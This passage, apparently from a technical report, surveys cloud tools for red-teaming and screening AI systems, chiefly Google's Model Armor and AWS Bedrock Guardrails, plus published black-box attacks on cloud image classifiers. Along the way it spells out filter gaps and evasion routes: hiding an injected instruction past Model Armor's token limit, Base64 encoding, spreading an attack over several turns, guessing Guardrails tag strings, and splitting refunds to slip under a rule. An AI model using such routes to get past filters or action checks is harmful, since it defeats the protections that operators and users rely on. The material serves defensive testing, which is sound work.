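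5. It runs every case several times and scores the traces with the Safety metric and its own two metrics.
6. People read the failures and a sample of the passes.
7. The team groups the failures, repairs the agent and repeats the run. It then adds the two metrics to a live monitor.

Google supplies the software that generates, runs and scores the cases, but the team has to write nearly everything that makes the test adversarial:

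| Part of the test | What Google supplies | What the team writes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | A generator for realistic tasks | The hostile goals and known attacks |
| Simulated user | A model and three ordinary personas | A hostile persona |
| Tool results | A way to replace them | The injected text |
| Scoring | Safety and general quality metrics | Rules for forbidden actions and bad advice |
| Live monitoring | Scheduling, sampling and alerts | Filters and any custom metrics |

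The three personas in Google's *User Simulation* are an expert, a novice and an evaluator, and none of them is hostile. A custom persona has a description and a list of behaviours, each with instructions for the simulator and signs that it has failed to follow them. The pharmacy's persona might claim to be a nurse, withhold details and repeat the request each time the agent refuses. Its signs of failure could include accepting the first refusal, because a simulator that gives up early would make the agent look safe.

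An ordinary Gemini model may be a poor attacker because its safety training may stop it from writing hostile messages, whereas Microsoft's service uses a model trained to attack. Google's simulator also receives only the agent's answers, without a judge's score, so it can't use one failed conversation to improve the next. A team that wants the full attacker-target-judge loop needs PyRIT, promptfoo or its own code.

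The default settings can also cause testers to miss failures. The simulator on Agent Platform stops after five turns, while the default in Google's open-source framework for building agents, the Agent Development Kit, is 20. An attack that needs eight turns would not succeed under the five-turn limit. Testers need to repeat runs because the temperature setting has no effect on some newer models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, so testers can't use it to make answers less random.

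The environment simulator returns prepared answers, so it is a weak test of damage that builds up over several real actions. A team could test for that damage by running the agent's commands in one of Agent Platform's isolated shell sandboxes, which became generally available in September 2026. The team would then check the container for damage, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but would have to write those checks itself.

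Google also monitors Gemini calls for abuse and can take action against a customer's whole project. A team should therefore run hostile tests in a separate project, after checking that Google's terms allow them.

### Is there a packaged red-teaming run?

As of late November 2026, Google's documentation describes no packaged red-teaming run for models or agents. The release notes list none up to 23 November, but this is weak evidence alone because they also omit the general release of the evaluation service. Google Cloud's *Optimize your agents* also lists no guide to red teaming, though it lists guides to simulation, monitoring and failure analysis. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* recommends red teaming as one of five kinds of evaluation, and suggests the general evaluation service as a tool that can help.

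Customers can pay for red teaming by consultants from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, according to Google Cloud's *Supercharge security with AI*. Other companies sell automated tests that work on Google Cloud. Cisco, for example, advertises that its AI Defense product does automated red teaming across more than 200 risk categories, though the number of categories doesn't measure how strong the tests are. The open-source tools garak and promptfoo also work with models on Google Cloud.

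### What the Wiz Red Agent tests

The Red Agent is an AI "attacker" that studies how an application behaves, then finds and confirms flaws in its logic, so despite its name it does not fill this gap. Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, launched it in public preview in April 2026. ITPro's *The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes* (2026) contrasts it with a red team that works from outside, because the Red Agent also uses Wiz's information about the customer's cloud systems.

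On the pharmacy's website, the Red Agent might discover that a customer can read someone else's order by changing a number in the web address. That flaw is serious but unrelated to how a model responds to an input. In its description, Wiz doesn't mention sending a chatbot many versions of a dosing question and judging the answers, or altering an image until a classifier gets it wrong.

Both kinds of test are relevant to agents. If an agent's account can read every customer's records, a prompt injection can do far more harm than if the account can read only one customer's. The Red Agent may help find such excess access, but the team still needs a separate test of whether the injection works. CodeMender, another Google product in preview, searches source code for vulnerabilities and does not replace that test either.

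### Model Armor

Model Armor screens prompts before they reach a language model and responses before they reach the user. It also works for applications on other clouds. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes filters for:

- prompt injections and jailbreaks
- hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content
- sensitive data, such as card numbers and passwords to cloud services
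- links to malicious websites
- child sexual abuse material, a filter that customers can't switch off

It can read text inside PDFs and Microsoft Office files. Image screening is in preview and works only in Google's US and EU multi-regions.

For the first two groups, the developer picks a confidence threshold, an option that Azure's Prompt Shields doesn't offer. "High" flags only near-certain matches, "medium and above" flags more, and "low and above" flags anything slightly suspicious. Google Cloud suggests starting at medium for injections and jailbreaks and at high for hate speech and harassment.

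Google Cloud describes the risk of false positives at the three settings as very low, moderate and high, without giving rates. A team can measure the rates in one run by setting the threshold to low and above, sending labelled attacks and harmless requests, and recording the confidence level for each. If 60 of 100 attacks come back as high confidence, 20 as medium and 12 as low, the three settings would catch 60, 80 and 92 attacks. The same calculation on the harmless requests gives the false positive rates.

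#### Templates, floor settings and modes

A *template* stores a set of filters and thresholds, and different applications can use different templates. Google Cloud recommends separate templates for prompts and responses because their risks differ. A *floor setting* defines the minimum protection that templates in a project, a folder of projects or an organisation must have.

According to a 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings*, a project's floor setting takes precedence over its folder's when the two conflict, so anyone who relies on a central rule should check which setting applies in each project. Since October 2026, administrators have also been able to use organisation policies to require particular filters in every new or updated template.

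In *inspect-only* mode, Model Armor logs violations and lets the text through. This is a good way to measure false alarms on real traffic, but the team must turn on Cloud Logging to see the violations. In *inspect-and-block* mode, Model Armor returns a verdict and the service that called it does the blocking, so developers who call Model Armor from their own code must write the part that stops the request.

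#### Text that Model Armor does not screen

The filters for injections, harmful content and child abuse material each handle up to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters of English. The sensitive-data filter handles about 130,000 tokens. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) list a limit of 2,000 tokens for all filters in May 2025, 10,000 for the injection filter in July 2025, and the current figure in August 2026.

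Gemini 4 models accept up to 1,048,576 tokens, 16 times as many as the injection filter. If a text exceeds the filter's limit, the filter still reports any match it finds. If it finds none, Google Cloud says the result is "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND". An application that blocks only on a match would let the text through, so an attacker could hide an instruction near the end of a long document. The application should treat a skipped check as a failed one, or split the text into overlapping pieces and check each. Model Armor's real-time streaming mode has no token limit.

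It also skips files over 4 MB and checks only the first 256 web addresses in a text. Google Cloud lists several other gaps that an attacker could use:

- Model Armor checks each message alone, so it may miss an attack spread over a conversation.
- It doesn't decode Base64 or other encodings, so the application has to do that first.
- It doesn't screen audio or video, or images inside documents.
- It doesn't support text and an image in the same request.

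A team should include all of these in its test set and confirm that the filter ran. According to Google documentation cited in Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, Agent Platform can skip the check and continue if Model Armor is unavailable. The model may therefore answer a prompt that Model Armor never checked, so the team should count skipped checks separately in its logs.

Test results also apply only to the version of the filter that was tested. Templates that use the "Stable" label moved to version 3 in most regions in September 2026, when version 4 became "Latest". Google Cloud reports that version 3 greatly reduced false positives and improved detection, but gives no figures. A team can name a version in its template so that the filter doesn't change between tests, but it has to switch to another version before Google retires that one. Google retires versions 1 and 2 in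 most regions on 17 December 2026.

#### Checking an agent's actions

Model Armor scans for hostile text, but a damaging request may look harmless. Google's *semantic governance policies*, in public preview since June 2026, check the action an agent is about to take. An administrator writes rules in plain English, such as a limit on refunds, and a model compares each proposed tool call with those rules and with the user's request. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to send an email, the policy engine can deny the call.

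Administrators can switch off the comparison with the user's request, but Google Cloud warns that this weakens protection against indirect injection. The engine doesn't support streamed model responses. Because a language model makes the decisions, the engine can make mistakes that a fixed rule in code would not. A trial mode logs the decisions without enforcing them, so a team can measure those mistakes before turning on enforcement.

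### Gemini's own filters and a second Gemini model

Google also offers configurable content filters for Gemini's responses and suggests using a second, cheaper Gemini model as a filter. *Safety (Responsible AI)* sets out the weaknesses of each:

| Filter | What it checks | Weaknesses Google lists |
|---|---|---|
| Configurable content filters | Gemini's responses, for sexual content, hate, harassment and dangerous content | Can't check prompts; little customisation beyond thresholds; may block harmless content or miss harmful content |
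| Second Gemini model | Inputs from users and tools, and responses, against the developer's own policy | Extra cost and delay; "extremely rare" missed violations |
| Model Armor | Prompts and responses, for attacks, harmful content and sensitive data | Extra cost and delay |

The pharmacy could use a second Gemini model to check doses, which neither of the other filters would do without custom rules. This model can also examine images, audio and video. Google Cloud recommends combining it with the content filters, instructions to the main model and the sensitive-data service when developers expect malicious use.

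The list understates the weaknesses of the last two filters. Model Armor's entry doesn't mention missed attacks, although the Model Armor overview describes several kinds of text the tool can't inspect. Google Cloud gives no evidence that a second Gemini model's misses are extremely rare. The small judge models in Gao's experiment missed many harmful responses. Gemini may do much better, but it has to read the hostile text, which could contain instructions aimed at the filter.

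Google Cloud calls the configurable filters robust against jailbreaks because they are separate from the main model. Jailbreaking the model doesn't switch off the filters, but an attacker may get the model to write its answer in a form that they don't recognise, so the team should test the model and filters together.

### Classifiers and tabular models

Google Cloud's documented tools for classifiers help a team watch or examine a model, but don't attack it.

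Model Monitoring compares the inputs a deployed model receives with its training data or with earlier inputs. It raises an alert when a feature's distribution changes by more than a threshold. For a feature with fixed options, one measure is the largest change in any option's share. If 40% of loan applicants rented their homes in the training data and 50% do now, the share of renters has changed by 0.10.

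An alert may mean that the economy has changed, a data feed has broken or a large attack is under way. A few adversarial rows among thousands would barely change the distribution. Like Grosse and colleagues' batch test, the method can't identify which rows are adversarial. The product stayed on the platform under a new name in April 2026, and Google Cloud's release notes list no change to it between then and late November.

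Google Cloud's *Cloud Monitoring metrics for Agent Platform* lists predictions per second among the platform's traffic charts. A black-box attack that needs thousands of queries per image could cause a visible rise in that rate. The charts also show an error percentage, but it can't include misclassified inputs because the platform doesn't have the correct labels.

The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) lets users examine a model's mistakes one at a time. It is an open-source program from Google researchers that runs in a browser or notebook and works with text, image and tabular models. Users can edit an input, compare the old and new predictions, and see which words or fields influenced them. LIT can also generate altered copies, for example by replacing words. LIT is useful for understanding a failure or finding ideas for an attack, but it is a slow way to measure robust accuracy. It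 is not a Google Cloud service and has no service guarantee, so teams should check that it still supports the versions of Python and the modelling library they use.

To attack a classifier, a team can run ART, Foolbox or another open library as a custom job on Agent Platform Serverless Training:

1. Package the attack library, its exact version number and the test script in a container.
2. For a white-box test, load a copy of the model in the job. For a black-box test, have the script call the deployed model and read its scores.
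3. Run the attack on a fixed set of labelled inputs.
4. Save the successful adversarial inputs and the robust accuracy to Cloud Storage.
5. Have the release pipeline compare the result with the previous version and block the release if accuracy under attack has fallen too far.

Google supplies the computers and storage for this, while the team supplies the attack, the rules for valid inputs and the pass mark. Black-box tests can take a long time. Running Square Attack on 1,000 images, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image, takes up to five million predictions, or about 14 hours at 100 predictions per second. The team should attack a separate copy of the deployed model so that customers' requests don't slow down.

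Agent Platform Pipelines can run Kubeflow pipelines, but a team that uses ART should leave out ART's unsafe Kubeflow component and give the job access only to its test data.

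## AWS's tools as Amazon documents them

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has tools that test how typing errors affect a language model, filter hostile prompts and check answers against formal rules, but it appears to have no counterpart to Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent. Most of these tools are part of Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents language models to customers. Customers train and run their own classifiers on a separate platform, SageMaker AI, where AWS closed several monitoring features to new customers in July 2026.

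### Robustness tests in Bedrock and fmeval

Bedrock's automatic evaluation jobs include a test of semantic robustness, a model's resistance to changes that keep a prompt's meaning. According to AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*, the software alters prompts in five ways:

- It converts the text to lower case.
- It adds keyboard typos.
- It writes numbers as words.
- It capitalises letters at random.
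- It adds or deletes spaces at random.

Bedrock makes about five altered versions of each prompt, so 200 prompts produce about 1,200 responses, including those to the originals. The score depends on the type of task, and a lower score is better for all four:

| Task | What Bedrock compares | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| General text generation | The wording of the responses | Word error rate |
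| Summarisation | BERTScore, a measure of similarity to a reference summary | Change as a percentage of the original score |
| Question answering | F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer | Change as a percentage of the original score |
| Classification | Accuracy | Change as a percentage of the original score |

AWS's page wrongly defines F1 as precision divided by recall. The correct formula is in Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*:

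F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Pacific" and the model answers "Pacific Ocean", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3. A chatbot that answers in full sentences will get a low F1 even when it is right, so testers should ask for short answers in their prompts.

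fmeval is AWS's open-source evaluation library. It covers the same four tasks, and developers can connect it to models outside AWS. Schwöbel and colleagues used it to compare seven anonymised models on question answering, but they plotted the absolute drop in score, whereas Bedrock reports a percentage. The choice can change which model looks better. If typos lower one model's F1 from 0.80 to 0.72 and another's from 0.40 to 0.34, the first has the larger absolute drop (0.08 against 0.06) but the smaller percentage drop (10% against 15%). In the seven-model comparison, the more accurate models tended to have larger absolute drops, probably because they had more to lose.

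The *word error rate* is the number of word replacements, additions and deletions needed to turn one response into the other, divided by the number of words in the first. Changing "Take one tablet daily" to "Take one tablet every day" takes two edits to a four-word sentence, or 50%. Changing the original to "Take four tablets daily" also gives 50%, though only this second change is dangerous. Sending the unaltered prompts twice and comparing the responses shows how high the rate is without any typos.

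These tests find sensitivity to harmless changes but not weaknesses to deliberate attacks. An example of such sensitivity is a pharmacy chatbot that gives the right dose for "250 mg" and the wrong one for "250mg". The software doesn't use the model's responses to select changes that are more likely to cause a failure, and none of the five changes resembles a role-play jailbreak or an injected instruction. In Schwöbel and colleagues' comparison, the model with the smallest percentage drops did not produce the least toxic text.

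fmeval's toxicity test comes closer to an attack. One of its datasets contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw offensive continuations, and a classifier scores what the model writes. But the sentences are fixed, and all the built-in datasets are in English.

Many tutorials run fmeval through SageMaker Clarify, which AWS closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* says that fmeval still works without Clarify and names Bedrock's evaluation jobs as the managed alternative.

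### Red teaming on AWS

AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running agents. In December 2025, AWS's *New Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Capabilities Power the Next Wave of Agentic AI* announced two additions relevant to testing. AgentCore Evaluations assesses the quality of an agent's behaviour, and Policy blocks actions the agent is not authorised to take, but neither searches for inputs that make an agent fail.

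AWS held its annual conference, re:Invent, from 30 November to 3 December 2026. Control of agents was a main theme, but neither ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) nor MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) mentions automated red-teaming of models or agents. Press reports can miss a small feature, so a company that wants automated red-teaming should ask AWS whether it offers it before buying elsewhere.

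AWS Continuum, one of the products at the conference, uses language models to find and repair vulnerabilities in a customer's code, and a new preview feature lists the customer's agents, including unofficial ones (Infobae's *Amazon amplía su alianza con OpenAI y anuncia nuevas herramientas de seguridad* (2026)). Like Google's CodeMender, it doesn't test how a chatbot answers a hostile prompt.

Other companies offer automated red-teaming tools for use with AWS. Protect AI, for example, announced in April 2025 that its product, Recon, worked with Bedrock and was available through AWS Marketplace. Teams can also use garak, promptfoo or PyRIT.

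### The prompt-attack filter in Bedrock Guardrails

Guardrails is Bedrock's set of filters for prompts and responses. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three kinds of attack that Guardrails can detect: jailbreaks, prompt injections and *prompt leakage*, which tries to make the model reveal its instructions or other confidential settings. The prompt-attack filter detects leakage in its Standard tier but not in its Classic tier.

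A harmless question can look much like a leakage attack. In one of AWS's examples of such an attack, the attacker asks the model for its instructions, and a pharmacy's customer might ask the chatbot to repeat the instructions for a medicine. A team should include harmless questions like the customer's when it measures false positives.

The developer's own instructions can also look like an attack, because both may give the model a role. An injection might, for example, tell a banking assistant that it is now a chef. Developers therefore put tags around the user's text, and the filter checks only what is inside them. AWS warns that if the tags are missing, two common ways of calling a model, InvokeModel and its streaming version, don't filter prompt attacks at all. The guardrail would still appear to be on, but testers can find the mistake by including an obvious attack that the filter is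 certain to catch when the tags are present.

The tag's name ends in a string that the developer chooses. If an attacker can guess the string, they could type the closing tag and put the rest of the attack after it, in text the filter doesn't check. Using a new random string for each request prevents this.

AWS defines all three attacks as user prompts, and its instructions for the filter don't cover text hidden in a document or tool result. The developer of an email assistant would have to submit each email to the filter and test whether the filter recognises injections in it.

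The filter has four strength settings: none, low, medium and high. "High" filters the most, which is the reverse of Google's Model Armor, where "high" flags only near-certain matches. A team that copied its settings from one cloud to the other could get far more or far fewer alarms than it intended. The developer also chooses whether to block a detected attack or only report it. The instructions give no detection or false positive rates, so a buyer needs its own measurements or outside tests.

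Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service, has a prompt safety classifier that AWS closed to new customers on 30 April 2026 (AWS, 2026). Older guides may still recommend it.

### InvokeGuardrailChecks

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one request, and each step carries different risks. In June 2026, AWS released InvokeGuardrailChecks, an interface that lets developers run a single check at any step without first creating a guardrail. Developers can check separately for jailbreaks, injections and leakage, and can also check for harmful content and personal information.

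AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes the API as detect-only. It returns numerical scores for severity and confidence but cannot block anything, so the developer has to write the code that blocks the text, lets it through, retries or logs it. The developer also has to decide what happens if the check itself fails, and for a step that makes a payment, the safe choice is to stop.

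Scores allow finer control than the filter's strength settings. As with Model Armor, a team can compare thresholds in a single run, and might then choose a lower one before a payment than before a web search.

False alarms add up over a long task. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and the alarms are independent, 26% of harmless 30-step tasks will trigger at least one alarm. At 0.1% per step, the figure is 3%. Developers therefore have good reason to check only the steps where hostile text could enter or where the agent could do damage.

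### Automated Reasoning checks

The filters above estimate whether text looks like an attack or contains harmful content. Automated Reasoning checks instead test whether an answer is consistent with what AWS calls a policy, a set of formal rules that connect variables such as a patient's age and the size of a dose. The service translates the answer into values for these variables and uses logic to check them against the rules.

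Suppose the pharmacy's policy allows children under 12 at most 250 mg of a medicine per dose. If the chatbot writes that a nine-year-old can take 500 mg, the translation is age = 9 and dose = 500, which breaks the rule. The result is the same whether the user wrote a jailbreak or was a parent asking an ordinary question. An input filter is unlikely to block the parent's question, because nothing in it is hostile.

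The logic is exact, but the service may mistranslate the answer. If the answer recommends "half a tablet" and the service gets the tablet's strength wrong, it will check the wrong dose. The check also covers only what the policy covers, so a policy about doses would not flag an answer that reveals another customer's order.

In June 2026, AWS added two ways to improve a policy automatically (AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026)). One changes the policy until it passes tests that the customer has written in ordinary language. The other rewrites the descriptions of variables to make translations less ambiguous. The first could produce a policy that passes those tests but handles other cases poorly, so a team with 50 tests might use 35 to refine the policy and keep 15 to check the result.

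AWS Greenlight, announced in preview at re:Invent 2026, applies automated reasoning to an agent's actions. According to Infobae, it translates a company's plain-language rules into rules for the agent, and a separate environment checks each action. Injected text that takes over the agent therefore can't switch off the check. Google's semantic governance policies serve a similar purpose but use a language model to make each decision.

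Greenlight's rules still need adversarial testing, because an attacker can look for actions they don't cover. If a rule requires approval for any refund above $100, an agent could issue two $60 refunds without breaking it.

### Amazon's method for detecting adversarial images

Amazon has published a detection method for classifiers that run on SageMaker. It uses the same kind of two-sample test as Grosse and colleagues, the maximum mean discrepancy, but compares the activations of the network's inner layers instead of the images themselves. AWS's *Detect adversarial inputs using Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor and Amazon SageMaker Debugger* demonstrates it on a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs:

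1. During training, Debugger saves the activations of the second-to-last layer on validation images. These are the reference for normal inputs.
2. After deployment, Debugger saves each incoming image, the model's prediction and the activations of the same layer.
3. Every hour, Model Monitor starts a custom program that compares the new activations with the reference.
4. The program reports a *detection rate*, the share of repeated tests that found a difference.
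5. It also scores each image by how much it contributed to the difference and lists the top 100 for people to inspect.

To see which layers are most useful, Amazon's researchers ran the test 100 times on each of six layers. Each run compared 100 normal images with 100 that PGD had altered:

| Layer | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 12 | 95% |
| 14 | 100% |
| 15 | 100% |

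The results for layers 1 and 4 are no better than chance at the test's 5% false alarm rate. The small pixel changes evidently have larger effects deeper in the network, just before the model outputs the wrong class.

AWS's documentation of the method contains two mistakes that anyone copying it would need to correct. AWS describes a p-value above 5% as evidence of a difference, but a p-value below 5% is the evidence. Part of the sample code also loads harmless images from CIFAR-10, although the model was trained on Tiny ImageNet, so those images could set off the alarm without any attack.

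As in Grosse and colleagues' experiments, the 100% results come from groups containing only adversarial images. A harmless change, such as customers switching to a new camera, could also raise an alarm. The list of suspicious images is also long for the amount of traffic, since each hourly job in the demonstration processed about 200 to 300 requests and a list of 100 would include at least a third of them.

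An attacker who knows about the test can try to evade it. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, on Amazon's research site, describes an attack that makes adversarial inputs resemble natural ones at every layer at once, and reports that the attack works against detectors of this kind. Researchers are still developing these detectors. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies a two-sample test to a language model's internal states to find attacks in batches of prompts.

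### Whether SageMaker still supports the method

New customers can't use the method as published. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) lists Model Monitor and Debugger among the features that AWS closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using them, but AWS plans no new features. The method's code was last updated in April 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms.

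AWS's suggested replacements don't reproduce the method. For studying activations, AWS's *Debugger availability change* recommends TensorBoard, which displays them during training, but the detector also needs activations from live requests. A new customer would have to write code to save these activations and schedule the two-sample test as a separate job. The core services for training and running models remain open to new customers, so a team can still use them to run an attack library such as Foolbox.

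For monitoring, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* offers open-source programs that compare each input field with the training data. By default, one of them raises an alert only when more than 30% of the fields have changed. If an attacker altered three of a loan model's 20 fields, or 15%, the program would raise no alert, even if every application that day were fraudulent. A lighter version, with a default limit of 5%, would raise one.

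The same programs can track a model's accuracy once the correct labels arrive. By default, they send an alert when accuracy falls below 0.80 or F1 falls below 0.70. If fraud is as rare as in the card data described earlier, a detector that missed every case would trigger only the F1 alert.

### A test job from prompts to release

The pharmacy could combine Bedrock's tools with an outside attack tool to test a new version of its chatbot:

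1. The team defines the failures and sets a limit for each before it sees any results.
2. It prepares 200 ordinary questions with short reference answers, 300 attacks that seek a wrong dose for a child, and 1,000 harmless requests, including some that resemble attacks.
3. It runs Bedrock's robustness test on the 200 questions. Each job handles one type of task (AWS's *Starting an automatic model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*), so a chatbot that also summarises leaflets needs a second job.
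4. It runs the attacks on the complete application in a test environment, once with Guardrails off and once with it on, and saves the responses. promptfoo or PyRIT can add attacks that adapt to the answers.
5. It submits the saved responses to a Bedrock evaluation job with a judge model. For a custom metric, the team supplies the judge's instructions and can add a rating scale (AWS's *Create a model evaluation job using custom metrics*). Here, the instructions would contain the dosing policy.
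6. People read every response that the judge flagged and a sample of the others.
7. The team sends the harmless requests with Guardrails on and counts how many it blocks.

The team should also check for missing results, because AWS's *Review a human-based model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock (console)* warns that some responses may be absent if a prompt caused an error. Bedrock allows one to three reviewers per prompt. With 300 prompts and two reviewers each, the team should expect 600 ratings and investigate if fewer arrive.

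The results might look like this:

| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in F1 under typing errors | 10% | 6% |
| Confirmed wrong doses, Guardrails off | None set | 12 of 300 |
| Confirmed wrong doses, Guardrails on | 0 of 300 | 1 of 300 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1% | 0.7% |

The filter stopped 11 of the 12 successful attacks, but even one getting through exceeds the limit, so the team doesn't release this version. The team could add an Automated Reasoning rule for children's doses, save the attack that got through for future tests, and repeat the run with some new attacks. If all 300 independent attacks then failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

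After the release, the team can keep scoring the chatbot's answers and stop the service if the scores become too poor. Delta Air Lines built a switch that blocks traffic to one of its agents within seconds when evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). A team that copies the idea should test whether an attacker could take the service offline by worsening the scores.

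## Independent tests of cloud models, filters and testing tools

The providers' documentation contains almost no detection rates, so evidence of how well their products work has to come from outsiders. Academic researchers have attacked cloud image classifiers since 2016. More recent tests compare filters that screen prompts for language models, and most of these tests come from companies that sell a competing filter.

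### Copying a cloud model through its answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked models on Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Prediction API. Both services trained a classifier on whatever data the customer uploaded. The researchers uploaded MNIST's handwritten digits, and each service produced a model with about 92% accuracy. They then attacked the two models using only the labels the services returned:

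1. They asked the service to label 100 digits.
2. They trained a substitute model on those labels.
3. They made a new version of each digit by changing its pixels slightly in a direction that affected the substitute's output.
4. They asked the service to label the new digits, added them to the training set and retrained the substitute.
5. After several rounds, they ran the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on the substitute and sent the altered digits to the service.

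Each round doubles the number of digits, so three rounds take 800 queries and six take 6,400. The researchers cut 6,400 to 2,000 by altering only a random selection of digits in the later rounds. With ε = 0.3, the services misclassified these shares of 10,000 altered digits:

| Queries | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic-regression substitute | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic-regression substitute |
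|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

Amazon's documentation described its model as a form of logistic regression, which is easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already raised such a model's error rate to 99% with full access to it, and Papernot's team did almost as well without that access. However, a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is easy to see, and a customer who trained a different kind of model might have got a different result.

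Papernot and colleagues also added many adversarial digits to the training data on Google's service. The resulting model still misclassified every altered digit after six rounds. Proper adversarial training requires generating new adversarial digits at each training step, which Google's service didn't allow. When the researchers did this on their own machine with ε = 0.3, the substitute attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time. However, that attack was FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM images could have no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD).

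### Google Cloud Vision from 2017 to 2019

Google Cloud Vision is a ready-made image service that Google trains on its own data. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested it through its public website on 7 April 2017. They added impulse noise, which makes randomly chosen colour values fully dark or fully bright. They began with 5% of the values and raised the share by five percentage points at a time until none of the returned labels related to the picture.

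On 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for every photograph. In one example, 10% noise changed the labels from "gazelle" and "antelope" to "leaf" and "flower". On 40 photographs of faces, the service stopped detecting a face at 23.8% noise on average.

Impulse noise can change a single pixel value by up to 255 steps, and people easily notice it, so this experiment is closer to a corruption test than to an attack limited to small changes. When Hosseini and colleagues filtered the noisy pictures before sending them to the service, it returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. They didn't test noise designed to get past the filter, so filtering may work against noise from a bad camera but not against an attacker.

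A more precise attack has to work with limited information, because Cloud Vision returns only a short list of labels with confidence scores and customers can't see the full set of possible labels. In *Black-box Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) start from a photograph of the class they want the service to report, such as a dog. They gradually blend in the picture they want misclassified while keeping "dog" on the returned list, and estimate the gradient from randomly altered copies.

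They measured success rates on an ImageNet classifier of their own, with ε = 0.05 and a randomly chosen wrong class for each image. The last column applies $2.40 per 1,000 queries, roughly what Clarifai, another image service, charged at the time:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class probability | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
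| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The attack still worked when the scores were hidden, but it needed over 200 times as many queries. On the live Google service, Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of skiers, with ε = 0.1, until Google labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. They show only this one image, which is enough to establish that the attack was possible in 2018 but not to calculate a success rate.

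*Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) describes the API as more robust than in previous years. The API still mislabelled rotated photographs, and again, preprocessing the pictures restored most of the labels.

### Whether laboratory results hold for commercial services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, and the image services of Alibaba and Baidu. They made adversarial images using substitute models and sent them to the four services. For each task, they used 200 photographs and 180 combinations of substitute model and attack, which gave 36,000 altered images.

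Scoring the answers was difficult because a service may label a photograph of a baseball "sports" with more confidence than "baseball", and each service uses its own set of labels. The researchers listed by hand which labels counted as correct. They also ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu.

Across ten object classes, the average misclassification rate with one family of substitutes was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for AWS and 6.4% for Alibaba. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, because other classes or scoring rules could change the order.

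Of the six laboratory conclusions checked, one held on the commercial services, two held in part and three did not. FGSM again transferred better than PGD, with a misclassification rate about seven percentage points higher. PGD is the stronger attack on a model whose internals the tester can see, but its many steps probably exploit details of the substitute that the cloud model doesn't share. Simpler substitutes did not reliably work better, and no single architecture was best.

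The total size of the change mattered more than the largest change to any one value. The researchers randomly raised or lowered every value by 0.1, repeating this up to 1,000 times until the image fooled the substitute. These images fooled Google 39.1% of the time and AWS 16.5%, well above the averages. A transfer test should therefore include crude attacks and several substitutes, even though PGD is the standard choice for white-box tests.

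None of these figures describes the current services. Google had already replaced the Prediction API by 2018. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) cites earlier research that found providers didn't adequately tell developers how their vision services were changing. A company that relies on Rekognition or Cloud Vision would have to repeat the tests.

### Prompt filters from all three providers

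Two of the comparisons here cover Azure, Google Cloud and AWS together. Wavestone, a consultancy, published *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, and GuardionAI, which sells a filter, published *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. Among academic benchmarks, *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes Azure's and Amazon's filters but not Google's, and *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) includes Azure's.

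Wavestone tested every filter at its default settings on a public dataset in which about a third of the prompts were malicious. All three cloud filters had an F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, above 80%. Azure's filter never flagged a harmless prompt, while Bedrock Guardrails was the best at blocking malicious ones.

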